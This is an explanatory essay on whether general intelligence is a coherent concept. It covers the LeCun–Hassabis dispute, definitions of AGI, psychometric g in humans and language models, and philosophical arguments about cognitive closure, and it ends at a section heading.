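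They argue that evolution shaped people for survival in the physical world. They support this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks people find easy, such as walking, are hard for computers, while tasks people find hard, such as chess, are much easier for computers. Walking feels simple because human brains are built for it. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever, but they deny that he is objectively good at chess, because it isn't difficult to write a program that plays much better. LeCun makes the same point with a $30 gadget that can beat its owner at chess. He also mentions the people who once calculated tables of logarithms for a living, work that computers now do far better.

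These examples show that people don't reach a very high level at some tasks, but they are much weaker evidence about the breadth of human intelligence. Carlsen learned chess, which didn't exist when human brains evolved, and he plays it well enough to beat every other person. That is hard to explain if human learning is confined to what evolution prepared it for. A mind that could do every task moderately well would be the most general mind in existence, even if a specialised machine could beat it at each one.

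Tasks that people can't learn at all would be better evidence. Goldfeder and colleagues mention echolocation, but some blind people learn to find their way by clicking their tongues and listening to the echoes, though much less precisely than a bat. LeCun gives a stronger example in the *Yann LeCun* episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast. He imagines cutting someone's optic nerve and inserting a device that scrambles the signals from its million or so fibres. The device scrambles them the same way every time, so all the information still reaches the brain. LeCun is sure the person would never learn to see as well as other people, even if the operation were done in infancy. Cells in the visual cortex connect mainly to their neighbours, so the brain relies on neighbouring fibres carrying signals from neighbouring points in the scene.

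Nobody has tried this, but the principle is plausible. A computer program could probably undo the scrambling by finding which fibres tend to be active together. If LeCun is right, human vision is specialised for a world in which nearby points are usually related. People live in such a world, so this built-in assumption presumably helps babies learn to see quickly.

### Counting what a brain cannot do

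After the scrambled nerve example, LeCun calculates how many visual tasks are possible. He treats each fibre as either on or off, and defines a visual task as a rule that assigns yes or no to every possible pattern of fibres. Two fibres can form four patterns, which allow 16 rules. Three fibres can form eight patterns, which allow 256 rules. A million fibres can form 2^1,000,000 patterns, which allow 2^(2^1,000,000) rules. LeCun says the visual cortex can compute only a tiny fraction of these, and concludes that people are "ridiculously specialized".

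The conclusion that a brain can follow only a sliver of the possible rules is certainly right. Even if a brain could store 10^16 bits, it could be in no more than 2^(10^16) states, and so could follow at most about that many of the roughly 2^(10^301,030) possible rules. But any computer that could fit inside the observable universe would also be limited to a sliver, so the calculation can't show that people are more specialised than some other mind might be.

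It also counts rules that nobody would want to follow. Nearly all of them are patternless lists of yeses and noes. Fewer than one in 1,000 has a description at least 11 bits shorter than the full list, because there are too few short descriptions. LeCun agrees that almost everything is random by any measure of complexity, but he replies that people think they are general because they can't imagine the tasks they can't grasp. In a container of gas, for instance, people can measure the pressure and temperature but have to ignore the individual molecules' paths. He thinks those paths could have a strong structure that humans are not wired to perceive.

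Some of the rules that look random to people might look simple to a differently built mind. But that mind would also find only a tiny share of the rules simple, since it would have no more short descriptions available than people do. Such ratios can't show how many useful tasks lie outside human reach, which is the more interesting question.

### Trade-offs between abilities

Gopnik argues that general intelligence doesn't exist because different problems need different abilities, and some abilities interfere with each other. In Scientific American, she explains that young children learn fast and flexibly and make new connections easily, but their rapidly changing minds make them poor long-term planners. She calls AGI "a very good marketing slogan" and expects similar trade-offs in machines.

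If she is right, a mind can't maximize every ability at once. This objection is more useful than the no-free-lunch theorem because it concerns abilities that people need. But minds could still differ in breadth. Most adults are reasonably good at both learning and planning, even if they learn some things less easily than a child.

Gary Lupyan, a cognitive neuroscientist quoted in the same article, doubts that intelligence tests measure anything more than a culture's current values and conditions. He points out that schoolchildren now learn programming and calculus, which would have been out of the question for people a few hundred years ago, but that this doesn't necessarily make them more intelligent than their ancestors. His example is also evidence against a narrow view of human specialisation. Brains can't have evolved much in that time, so those ancestors could presumably have learned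 calculus too if someone had taught them.

### LeCun and Hassabis

In December 2025, LeCun argued on the podcast The Information Bottleneck that human generality is an illusion. He said people are general only "in all of the problems that we can imagine", as reported in Fast Company's *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided?* (2025). Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence.

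The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* summarises Hassabis's reply. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the kind of problems it learns from, as the no-free-lunch theorem suggests. By "general" he meant that a system's architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He thinks human brains and the large models behind today's AI systems come close to this because they are approximately Turing machines, the idealised computers that can run any program.

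They also disagreed about what chess shows. LeCun said people are bad at chess because they lack the memory to explore many lines of play at once. Hassabis found it amazing that people, with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering, had invented chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747. He conceded that Carlsen, with limited memory and time, may not play perfectly.

Goldfeder and colleagues answered Hassabis in their February paper. They denied confusing the two terms and said humans have neither kind of intelligence. They doubted that brains are even approximately Turing machines, but said it wouldn't matter if they were, because people have limited time, memory and attention, and so can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

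Much of the dispute between LeCun and Hassabis is about the word "general". Both accept that finite minds must specialise and that computers beat people at chess. In the interview with Manyika, LeCun says he has no doubt that machines will one day match human intelligence in every domain, and that he objects only to the word. Hassabis uses "general" for what a system could learn with unlimited resources. Goldfeder and colleagues use it for what a system can do with the resources it has, so a system can be general in his sense but not in theirs.

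The underlying factual disagreement is about how far a mind with realistic limits can get from the problems that shaped it. Hassabis can cite everything people have learned that evolution never prepared them for, while LeCun can cite how badly they do at some of it, as well as tasks nobody may have thought of. Hassabis's appeal to unlimited time and memory doesn't help much here, since nobody has either. His examples of chess and aircraft are better evidence, because people with ordinary brains produced them.

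### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues want AI researchers to replace the goal of AGI with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI). A system has SAI if it can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. They measure it by how quickly the system acquires new skills. They grant that this is close to Chollet's definition, but they reject his use of humans as the standard and of the word "general".

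They arrive at SAI by testing whether existing definitions are feasible, consistent and possible to assess. They argue that definitions covering every computable task aren't feasible, and that definitions covering only human tasks are inconsistent because they call something general that isn't. Their table lists OpenAI's definition twice, once credited to Morris and colleagues. They mark it as inconsistent in one row and impossible to assess in the other. They consider speed of adaptation easier to assess than a list of accomplishments, because no one can test every skill.

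SAI is probably a better goal than copying people, because it includes useful abilities that no human has, which a profile of human abilities tends to miss. But a system that could learn to beat people at everything they do, and then learn other tasks, would be general by most people's standards. Goldfeder and colleagues avoid the no-free-lunch theorem by limiting SAI to human tasks and other useful ones. A defender of AGI can limit AGI to the same tasks without adopting a new term.

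Goldfeder and colleagues' definition also lacks a way to weight different skills, whereas Legg and Hutter's uses a reference machine to weight environments. Two systems may learn different skills at different speeds, so comparing them requires deciding which skills matter most. Goldfeder and colleagues leave the meaning of "utility" to other work and mention economic value and social agreement as candidates.

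Goldfeder and colleagues recommend using different AI systems to predict how proteins fold and to fold laundry. AlphaFold succeeded at predicting the shapes of proteins because it was designed and trained for that one problem. They expect a system doing both jobs to be worse at each than a specialist, unless it develops specialised parts. As an example, they cite language models that send each request through only some of their components.

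That exception makes the prediction hard to test. If a single system matched the specialists at both jobs, Goldfeder and colleagues could say that it must have specialists inside it. They might be right about how it works, but anyone who wanted one system for both jobs would still have it. GPT-6 Astra is at least some evidence against the view that breadth makes a system much worse at individual tasks, since this general-purpose model did extremely well on both research mathematics and unfamiliar games. Neither result shows how it would compare with an equally expensive system built for only one of them.

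### A word people may never agree on

In 1956, the British philosopher W. B. Gallie introduced the idea of an essentially contested concept. Competent speakers keep disagreeing about how to apply such a concept even when they have all the facts and none of them is confused. The concept expresses approval as well as describing something, so people with different values apply it differently. Democracy is a common example. Two people may know exactly how a country chooses its leaders, but one calls it a democracy because the votes are counted fairly, while the other refuses to because only the rich can afford to run.

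*Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, a preprint from June 2026, applies the idea to AGI. Calling something intelligent is usually praise. Intelligence also has many components, and new cases can change what people include in it. Rival camps know that others use the term differently, and they exploit this. The preprint leaves open whether AGI meets all of Gallie's conditions, especially the one requiring rivals to recognise a common exemplar. LeCun and his co-authors reject the obvious exemplar, the human mind.

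If the comparison with Gallie's concepts is sound, more evidence about what AI systems can do won't by itself settle whether they are AGI. The preprint's example is from 2023, when researchers claimed to see "sparks" of AGI in an early version of GPT-4. Their critics largely agreed with them about what the model had done but disputed whether it counted as general intelligence. Much the same happened after the claims about Astra in September 2026.

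Part of the dispute could still be resolved. Chollet measures how efficiently a system learns, and Hendrycks and colleagues measure which human abilities it already has. They could use two different words and both be right, as Carnap found with the two meanings of "probability". People would still compete over who gets to use the name AGI, because it brings money and prestige. The definition also affects the law. Mitchell points out in Scientific American that policies referring to AGI could apply differently depending on how it is defined, and Wang thinks that no regulation could fit every definition.

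Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, responds to the complaint that AGI is too vague to be useful by arguing that a vague destination can still give a clear direction from far away. Someone in Hamburg who wants to drive to the Alps should go south, even though nobody can say exactly where the Alps begin. AI research was in a similar position for decades. A chess program that couldn't play draughts was a long way from AGI by anyone's definition, so researchers could agree that a program able to play both was a step towards it.

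Irving's reply becomes weaker as AGI gets closer. A driver who has promised to call on reaching the Alps needs to know where they begin once he is in the foothills. AI systems now meet some definitions of AGI and fail others, so a contract or law that takes effect when AGI arrives needs a precise definition. Irving's point also assumes that the competing definitions lie in roughly the same direction, which may not be true. Training a system on thousands more human tasks would bring it closer to AGI as Morris and colleagues define it but might not improve its ability to learn, and Goldfeder and colleagues think that pursuing human-like breadth leads researchers in the wrong direction.

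### Generality as a matter of degree

A defender of general intelligence only has to claim that some minds do well over a wider range of the problems that arise in this world than others. This doesn't require any mind to be able to solve every problem, or people to be the standard for all minds. In this sense, a person is more general than a crow, a crow is more general than a chess program, and some future machine could be more general than a person.

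Dhar and colleagues define a system's generality as its expected performance over a distribution of tasks, meaning a list of possible tasks and how likely each one is to come up. This definition doesn't require a permanent set of test questions or a hidden quantity called intelligence that explains the results. In their example, three engineers each build a robot to play handball, badminton and polo. The first treats only handball and badminton as important, and the robot fails at polo. The second looks for a single "athletic intelligence" behind all three sports, which Dhar and colleagues think doesn't exist. The third trains the robot for good average performance across the three sports and succeeds.

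An average doesn't show how a system's successes are spread across levels of difficulty, so they add a second measure, adapted from José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues. It starts from a curve showing how often the system succeeds at each level. Generality is one divided by the spread of those successes, so a wider spread means lower generality. Here are three invented systems, with difficulty running evenly from 0 to 10.

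| System | Tasks it succeeds at | Average success | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | All up to difficulty 5, none above | 50% | 3.2 | 0.31 |
| B | Half at every difficulty | 50% | 6.5 | 0.15 |
| C | All up to difficulty 1, none above | 10% | 0.29 | 3.5 |

A and B have the same average, but A is twice as general. B fails at half of even the easiest tasks and succeeds at half of the hardest, as a specialist would if half of the tasks were in its field. C can do almost nothing, but it has by far the highest generality because its few successes all lie within a narrow range of difficulty. Generality here measures only how tightly a system's successes cluster by difficulty, so it needs to be read alongside the average.

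Both numbers depend on the distribution of tasks. By the no-free-lunch theorem, no learner is better than any other if every conceivable task is equally likely. Tasks in a hospital and on a farm have much more in common, because both places have the same physical laws and the same kinds of people. A defender of generality can reasonably restrict the claim to distributions like these, but has to specify which one, because a system could be more general than people on office tasks and less general than a crow on forest tasks.

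The claim could also be false, or true only within narrow limits. Gopnik's example of children suggests that getting better at one kind of problem can make a mind worse at others. If that usually happened, minds would differ mainly in what they were good at and very little in how general they were.

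## Whether abilities rise and fall together, in people and in AI models

In 1904, the British psychologist Charles Spearman reported that people who scored well on one mental test usually scored well on others, even when the tests seemed to have little in common. Psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold, and they have found it in many cultures and with many sets of tests. It is the opposite of what we would expect if getting better at one kind of problem usually made a mind worse at others.

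Researchers use correlations to measure whether abilities rise and fall together. A correlation is 0 when two sets of scores are unrelated and 1 when they rise and fall exactly together. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) puts the average correlation between people's scores on different mental tests at 0.45 to 0.50, and cites similar findings for dogs, deer and orangutans.

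Spearman thought people's abilities rise and fall together because of a single general intelligence, which he called g. Researchers have since looked for the same pattern in AI models, so this part of the dispute about generality can draw on measurements, though it is harder to settle what they mean.

### How a table of correlations becomes one factor

Suppose a large group of people take tests of vocabulary, arithmetic and reasoning, and every pair of tests correlates at 0.6.

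| | Vocabulary | Arithmetic | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Arithmetic | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Reasoning | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 |

A statistician first rescales the scores so that each test has a variance (a measure of spread) of 1, which makes the total variance 3. She then looks for the weighted sum of the three scores that varies most from person to person. The squares of the weights have to add up to 1, since otherwise she could increase the variance just by using bigger weights. All three tests are alike here, so each gets the same weight, 1/√3. The variance of the weighted sum is:

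(1 + 1 + 1 + 6 × 0.6) ÷ 3 = 2.2

The 6 is there because each of the three pairs counts twice. Statisticians call this weighted sum the first principal component and its variance, 2.2, the first eigenvalue. The first component accounts for 2.2 ÷ 3, or 73 per cent, of the total variance. Two further components, each with a variance of 0.4, account for the rest.

One number per person, the first component, captures nearly three-quarters of the differences between people on these tests. For comparison, the first component of three completely unrelated tests would account for a third.

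The percentage also depends on the method. Principal component analysis includes all the variation in scores, even variation from measurement errors and skills that matter on only one test. Factor analysis, which Spearman pioneered, is designed to describe only what the tests have in common. If a single factor produces all the correlations of 0.6, each test must correlate with that factor at √0.6, or about 0.77. The factor then accounts for 60 per cent of the variance, compared with 73 per cent for the first principal component of the same table.

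### Getting g without a general ability

In 1916, the psychologist Godfrey Thomson argued that the factor need not correspond to anything in people's heads. He supposed that the mind contains many small, independent processes and that each test draws on a sample of them.

For example, say there are 1,000 processes, each test uses 600 of them at random, and a person's score is the sum of how well those 600 work. Two tests will share about 360 processes, so their scores will correlate at 360 ÷ 600, or 0.6. This produces the same table as before, with the same eigenvalue of 2.2. But there is no general ability, and how well one process works in a person is unrelated to how well the other 999 work.

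Fourati takes the positive manifold as a sign that abilities reinforce one another, and he uses this interpretation to support his measure. Thomson's example shows that a positive manifold doesn't imply reinforcement, since none of his processes helps any other.

Abilities might reinforce one another all the same. Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed this in 2006 under the name mutualism. A child with a large vocabulary can follow more of an arithmetic lesson, for instance, and a child who reasons well can work out what new words mean. In a simple version of their model, each ability x grows until it reaches its own limit K plus a fraction m of the other abilities:

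x₁ = K₁ + m(x₂ + x₃)

If all three limits are 10 and m is 0.25, every ability settles at 20. If another child has a vocabulary limit of 15 and is otherwise the same, her vocabulary settles at 26, and her arithmetic and reasoning rise to 22 even though their limits haven't changed. Across many children whose limits are unrelated, any two abilities correlate at 0.64. Reducing m to 0.236 lowers the correlation to 0.6 and gives the same table again.

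A table of correlations therefore can't show which explanation is right. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) separates psychometric g, the statistical summary, from psychological g, a single capacity that causes the correlations. The evidence for psychometric g is very good. General factors from different sets of tests correlate with each other above 0.95, and they predict how people do at school and at work. But a summary can predict things without causing them, just as a stock-market index is a good guide to how most shares did today but doesn't move any of them.

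We can learn little about how broad any one mind is from even a very strong g, because g describes differences within a group. If a hundred pocket calculators had faulty chips, some worse than others, the worst would get the most additions, multiplications and square roots wrong. Scores on the three would correlate strongly, even though none of the calculators could do anything except arithmetic. A hundred people could also all be extremely versatile and show no positive manifold, if each one's strengths were matched by weaknesses elsewhere.

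This is a problem for Gignac and Szodorai's proposal that "artificial general intelligence" should refer to the positive manifold in AI systems rather than to a level of ability. Their definition would make the term measurable, but a group of very limited machines could then count as having AGI.

### Hundreds of models take twelve tests

Ilić and Gignac treated language models as if they were people taking a set of tests. The final version of their study starts with results from March 2024 for 3,862 models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Ilić and Gignac then removed near-duplicates, partly by comparing names, which left 591 models. They got similar results with larger samples of 1,599 and 2,415.

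Researchers assembled twelve tests that they expected to measure four abilities: reasoning, mathematical knowledge, reading and specialist knowledge. Nine came from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam that covers school and professional subjects.

All 66 correlations between the tests were positive, and they averaged 0.73, well above the usual figure for people. A general factor accounted for 66 per cent of the variance, compared with 40 to 50 per cent in people.

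The four expected abilities didn't appear. A statistical model with a general factor above four narrower ones produced negative variances, which are impossible, and a model with a single factor fitted poorly. Ilić and Gignac got an acceptable fit with a general factor, one extra factor for knowledge and reading combined, and extra correlations between three pairs of tests. The general factor was clearly large, but they chose this structure after looking at the data, so it needs checking on other AI models.

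Part of the reason g is stronger in language models than in people is probably that the models' tests were more reliable. A model doesn't get tired, so it can answer thousands of questions, and random errors average out. When Ilić and Gignac looked only at the six tests with 52 questions or fewer, the average correlation fell to 0.63.

The tests were also quite similar. None involved spatial ability, for example. Ilić and Gignac reply that even the verbal parts of a standard human intelligence test correlate at only 0.55 to 0.60. This is a fair point, but their own tests of law and ethics, health, and miscellaneous facts correlated at 0.98 or 0.99, which makes them almost the same test. A nurse can know a lot about health and very little about international law, but language models learn both from the same huge collections of text, and a model that has absorbed more of one has generally absorbed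 more of the other.

Ilić and Gignac chose the cautious term "artificial general ability" for their result, partly because they had no spatial tests and partly because the scores might reflect what the models had learned rather than how well they could deal with something new.

### Later models are better at everything

Krakauer collected scores for 39 well-known models, released between February 2019 and December 2025, on 14 benchmarks. More than half of the scores are missing, because developers stop reporting old benchmarks and the early models were never tested on the new ones. Eight benchmarks had enough models in common to compare, and all 28 correlations between them were positive, with an average of 0.82.

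Only 19 models had scores on all five of his main benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic problems, competition mathematics, coding and graduate-level science. Among these models, the first component accounted for 90 per cent of the variance in scores.

Krakauer compares this with Ilić and Gignac's 66 per cent, but the gap is smaller than it looks because they used factor analysis and he used principal components. An average correlation of 0.73 across 12 tests implies that the first principal component explains at least (1 + 11 × 0.73) ÷ 12, or 75 per cent, of the variance.

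A high figure is also to be expected because AI models have improved on every benchmark over the years. Newer models will therefore beat older ones at nearly everything, even if the abilities are otherwise unrelated. Similarly, shoe size correlates with vocabulary among children aged 5 to 15 because older children have bigger feet and know more words. If release date accounted for 60 per cent of the variance on each of two benchmarks, and nothing else connected them, their scores would correlate at 0.6. In Krakauer's data, release date accounts for between 47 and 72 per cent of the variance, depending on the benchmark.

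He corrected for this by fitting a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and analysing how far each model scored above or below the line. All ten correlations between the five benchmarks stayed positive, and the first component still accounted for 77 per cent. Models that scored above the line on one benchmark usually did so on the others.

The correction does not remove differences between models released at the same time, such as their size. Ilić and Gignac found that a model's number of parameters (the adjustable values it learns in training) correlated at 0.54 with its score on the general factor, and scores rose most steeply up to about 10 billion parameters. Size might provide a general capacity, which would be the nearest thing to Spearman's g in a machine. Or a larger model might have room for more of the small, separate skills that Thomson had in mind.

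Krakauer mentions two more reasons for caution. Language models learn from overlapping collections of internet text, which may give them the same strengths and weaknesses. Their developers also know which benchmarks people watch, and a laboratory that works hard on five of them will do well on all five. The correlations will then partly reflect how hard each laboratory tried.

Benchmarks of this sort may also resemble one another more than they resemble other uses of the models. Dhar and colleagues compared models' results on Chollet's ARC puzzles with their rankings on LMArena, where the public votes for the answers it prefers. Models that did better on one did not reliably do better on the other.

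### The supposed fall of g

Krakauer's title refers to a change between generations of models. He grouped the models into four periods and analysed each period separately, using four of his benchmarks.

| Period | Models | Variance explained by the first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
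| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

In his account, laboratories at first all built bigger models and trained them on more data, so every ability improved together. The laboratories then began to specialise, for example in models that reason at length before answering, and the general factor weakened.

The drop to 64 per cent is no evidence of this, because with only four models, random scores on four benchmarks would give a first component of roughly 60 per cent. With three models the figure would be about 70 per cent, so the first row isn't informative either. Krakauer acknowledges that he had too little data to test the last period statistically.

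The comparison between the middle periods is better. On all five benchmarks, with seven models in each period, the first component fell from 92 to 77 per cent. The models in each period came out within about a year of each other, so general progress over time can't explain much of the drop. But seven models is still a very small sample, and specialisation isn't the only possible cause. As models approach full marks on a benchmark, the remaining differences between them are increasingly due to luck, which doesn't correlate across tests. Krakauer himself describes benchmarks losing their usefulness this way.

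He also subtracted the first component from the scores, after which seven of the ten correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. Krakauer concludes that once the general factor is removed, more of one ability comes at the expense of another, which would support Gopnik's view that abilities interfere with each other.

But the subtraction itself creates negative correlations. In the example with three tests, no ability harms any other, yet the leftover scores correlate at exactly −0.5 because each person's leftovers add up to zero. For five tests with equal weights, the same arithmetic gives an average of about −0.25. The weights in Krakauer's analysis were nearly equal, so his −0.24 is what we would expect without trade-offs.

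The leftover correlations stayed positive between competition mathematics and graduate-level science (0.59) and between school arithmetic problems and coding (0.53). These pairings hint at a division between hard reasoning and routine step-by-step work. The division may not be stable, since the correlation between mathematics and science fell from 0.92 to 0.13 between the two middle periods.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that supplied some of Krakauer's scores, publishes a Capabilities Index that gives each model a single score. Epoch assumes that each model has one level of capability and each benchmark one level of difficulty, which lets it compare models that never took the same tests. When Epoch examined the variation in scores that remained after the first component, it found a smaller pattern that separated models good at long tasks with software tools from models good at mathematics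 and images. Anthropic's Claude models were so typical of the first group that Epoch named the pattern "Claudiness". A single number is evidently a good summary of such scores, but it leaves out differences that would matter to a customer choosing between two models.

### Eighteen scales in place of one

An average score is even less useful for predicting whether a model will get a particular question right. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) introduces ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"), a method that rates questions and models on the same scales.

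Of the 18 scales, eleven cover mental abilities such as logical reasoning, attention and understanding other minds, and five cover fields of knowledge. The last two cover how unusual a question is and how long it takes, which make it harder without requiring more ability. Each scale starts at 0, for a question that makes no demand of that kind, and has descriptions for levels up to "5 or more". In a classic puzzle, Sally puts a marble in a basket, Anne moves it while Sally is away, and the test-taker has to say where Sally will look. This might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

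Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o rate 16,108 questions from 20 existing benchmarks. As a check, five people rated a sample and agreed on a level for each question. GPT-4o's ratings correlated with theirs at 0.86 on average.

They then gave the questions to 15 language models. A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it has an even chance of answering correctly, counting only questions whose demands on the other scales are no higher. On natural science, for example, the largest Llama 3.1 model has an ability of 4.3. A model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales will probably fail a question that demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, because its ability on the second scale is only 2.

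Zhou and colleagues trained a small program for each model to predict the probability that the model would answer a question correctly. The program's inputs were the question's 18 ratings and an estimate of how hard the answer was to guess. They scored these programs by AUROC, the chance that the program gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen question the model got right than to a randomly chosen one it got wrong. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

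The programs averaged 0.84 on new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 on tasks left out of their training, and 0.75 on whole benchmarks left out. Zhou and colleagues trained a language model to make the same predictions from the text of each question. It did equally well on familiar tasks, but fell to 0.79 on new tasks and much further on new benchmarks. The ratings seem to capture features of questions that also help predict results on unfamiliar material, though less accurately.

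Microsoft, one of the institutions involved, reports in its article *ADeLe* about 88 per cent accuracy in predicting how models such as GPT-4o perform on new tasks. In the 2025 paper, 0.88 is the AUROC for GPT-4o on familiar tasks, and the AUROC for new tasks is 0.85. An AUROC of 0.88 doesn't mean that 88 per cent of predictions are right.

### What the predictions show about a single number

A model's average score always has an AUROC of exactly 0.5 because it gives the same forecast for every question, so it can't separate the questions the model will get right from those it will get wrong. This result therefore doesn't count against a single general ability. Someone who believes in one would also rate each question for difficulty, and predict success whenever the model's ability exceeded it. A fair test would compare predictions from one scale of ability and difficulty with predictions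 from eighteen.

Some of ADeLe's scales are probably unnecessary for prediction. The demands they rate tend to rise together, with two pairs correlating above 0.8, and Zhou and colleagues report that six of the ratings predict almost as well as the full set.

The profiles are better evidence against a single number. If one model has a level of 5 in history and 3 in logic, and another has 3 in history and 5 in logic, their averages are equal. But the first will usually do better on a hard history question and the second on a hard logic puzzle, so no single score for each model can predict both results.

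Zhou and colleagues found real differences of this kind. Knowledge depended mostly on a model's size. Logic and mathematics improved greatly in models that reason at length before answering, even in fairly small ones trained to imitate a larger reasoning model. Those small models reason well but have limited knowledge, so the two abilities don't always rise together. Understanding of other minds also seemed to improve, but the researchers tested it with only about 300 questions.

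The method has another advantage over factor analysis. In a version that Nature published in 2026, Zhou and colleagues note that Ilić and Gignac found one general factor, whereas an earlier study by Burnell and others found three, which they interpreted as reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. Such results depend on which models are in the sample, and new models appear every few months. An ADeLe profile uses only the answers of the model being tested, so it doesn't change when others are released. It does depend on which scales the researchers chose and on GPT-4o's ratings of what each question demands.

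A strong general factor can exist alongside useful ability profiles. In the example with three tests, the first component captures 73 per cent of the variance, but the remaining 27 per cent could include the differences someone needs to know about. According to Microsoft's article, the same model can score above 90 per cent on one "reasoning" benchmark and below 15 per cent on a more demanding one. Only a measure that takes account of what each question requires can explain that gap.

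### Experiments that could decide between the explanations

A better study of g in AI models would use several dozen models released within a few months of each other and trained separately by different laboratories. The tasks would be written after training had finished, so that no laboratory could have prepared for them. They would have to be hard enough that no model came close to full marks, and as different as possible, such as proving theorems, negotiating a price, reading a map, and finding the fault in a machine from its sounds. The study should also compare models that took similar amounts of computing to train.

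If the first component still explained about 77 per cent of the variance in those conditions, that result would be hard to attribute to progress over time or preparation for well-known tests. If its share fell close to what unrelated scores would produce, the positive correlations among today's benchmarks would mostly reflect how laboratories build and test their models.

To find out what causes the correlations, researchers need to change one ability and watch the others. They can hardly do this cleanly with people, but they can make identical copies of an AI model and give one copy extra training in a subject such as arithmetic. On Thomson's theory, the trained copy should improve at other tasks to the extent that they use the same small processes. Mutualism predicts that it should also learn other subjects faster afterwards, even those that share little with arithmetic. If a single capacity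 underlies all abilities, practice that affects only arithmetic should leave the other scores unchanged, while anything that increases the capacity should raise them all. If the copy got worse at other tasks however the researchers arranged the training, that would be direct evidence for the trade-offs Gopnik describes.

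## The case that some minds are beyond human understanding

Several philosophers and scientists give reasons to think that some minds would be beyond human understanding because they would reason with concepts that no human can acquire. Not every highly capable mind would be like this. A machine could beat people at every task they know of and still be easy to follow, since it might think in familiar steps, only faster and with fewer mistakes, and explain any of them to someone who asked. These arguments are about whether people could understand a mind, not whether they could predict it, which is what Vinge doubted.

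### Problems and mysteries

The linguist Noam Chomsky divides questions into problems, which human minds are equipped to solve, and mysteries, which they are not. In his example, a rat can learn its way through many kinds of maze, but not one that requires a right turn at every prime-numbered junction (the second, third, fifth, seventh and so on), because it has no concept of a prime number. Humans are animals too, so Chomsky expects some questions to be as hopeless for people as that maze is for the rat. He suggested that one of them might be what causes people to act as they do.

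He thinks a mind can't have abilities without having such limits. In his view, children can learn a language from fragments of speech because their minds come prepared for languages with a certain structure. The same preparation makes it hard or impossible for them to learn a language with a very different structure. A mind with no built-in structure would not have this bias, but it wouldn't learn anything either. The no-free-lunch theorems support him here, since they imply that a learner needs some built-in assumption to do better than chance.

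The philosopher Jerry Fodor generalized the argument in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983). He argued that the mind has some initial structure on any theory, even one that treats it as a single all-purpose learning device. That structure determines which concepts the mind can form, so there will be thoughts it can't have. Fodor added that people readily accept this about other species, and that nobody would take seriously a proof that spiders must be able to grasp the true science.

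A weak version of Fodor's conclusion is certain, since no brain could memorise a random number with 10^20 digits. But a fixed structure doesn't guarantee the more interesting claim, that whole kinds of thought are out of reach. Decimal notation has only ten digits and rigid rules, yet it can express every whole number. It can't express a third exactly in a finite number of digits, so its structure does exclude something. Fodor's argument makes it likely that human thought excludes something too, but doesn't show whether people would need it to understand the world.

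### McGinn's cognitive closure

McGinn's *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (1989) defined the idea precisely. A type of mind is cognitively closed to a property if its ways of forming concepts "cannot extend to a grasp" of that property, and closed to a theory if they can't extend to understanding it. Monkeys are presumably closed to the property of being an electron, but that doesn't make electrons any less real. Most closure is relative, meaning that some minds can solve a problem that others can't. For example, people can do arithmetic but armadillos can't. Closure would be absolute if no possible mind could solve the problem.

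McGinn's main example is how brains produce consciousness. He assumes that some ordinary natural property of the brain explains it, and asks how people might discover that property. People can observe their own experiences by looking inward, but not how those experiences depend on the brain. When they look at a brain, they see only things arranged in space, and McGinn thinks no spatial property could make the link intelligible. Scientists can also infer things they can't see, as they did with molecules. But he argues that they infer only what they need to explain their observations, and observations of the brain never include experience. If there is no other way to form a concept of the property, people will never have one.

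McGinn may have missed a source of concepts other than perception and introspection. He grants that mathematical concepts don't seem to come from either, and he imagines a mind that could solve the mind-body problem by thinking about brains in the same abstract way. People already think about numbers this way, so it's hard to be sure that they could never think about brains like this.

In *Problems in Philosophy*, McGinn (1993) extends the diagnosis to free will, the self, meaning and knowledge, and proposes a common cause. He conjectures that people make sense of things by "combinatorial atomism with lawlike mappings", or CALM. They start with simple elements and learn the rules for how these combine and change. Physics does this with particles, geometry with lines and planes, and linguistics with words. Someone who knows the words and the grammar can work out why a new sentence means what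 it does. Consciousness doesn't seem to consist of smaller parts put together, so this method fails to explain it.

To show what closure would be like from the inside, McGinn imagines intelligent beings who can't conceive of gaps within an object. They understand the space between two rocks, but they think of each rock as solid all the way through. They could never explain how anything can be compressed. A squashed sponge might strike them as a deep philosophical puzzle, although the answer is simple for anyone who can conceive of gaps in matter.

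He distinguishes closure, which puts a subject out of the mind's reach, from bias, which only makes it hard. He compares the mind to a Swiss army knife, where one tool can sometimes do another's job badly, but some jobs can't be done with any of the tools. Centuries of failure in philosophy might therefore show only that people have been using mental abilities poorly suited to its problems.

McGinn asks readers to take his hypothesis seriously, not necessarily to believe it, and admits he has nothing as well developed as a theory of grammar to support CALM. Some of his own examples also count against CALM as a limit on science. He says quantum physics and Newton's gravity seem mysterious because they don't fit the pattern well, but people discovered both theories and use them with great success. McGinn's opponents reply that people can build an accurate theory of something without grasping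 it intuitively, and that only the intuitive grasp may be beyond us.

### People who never get past nine

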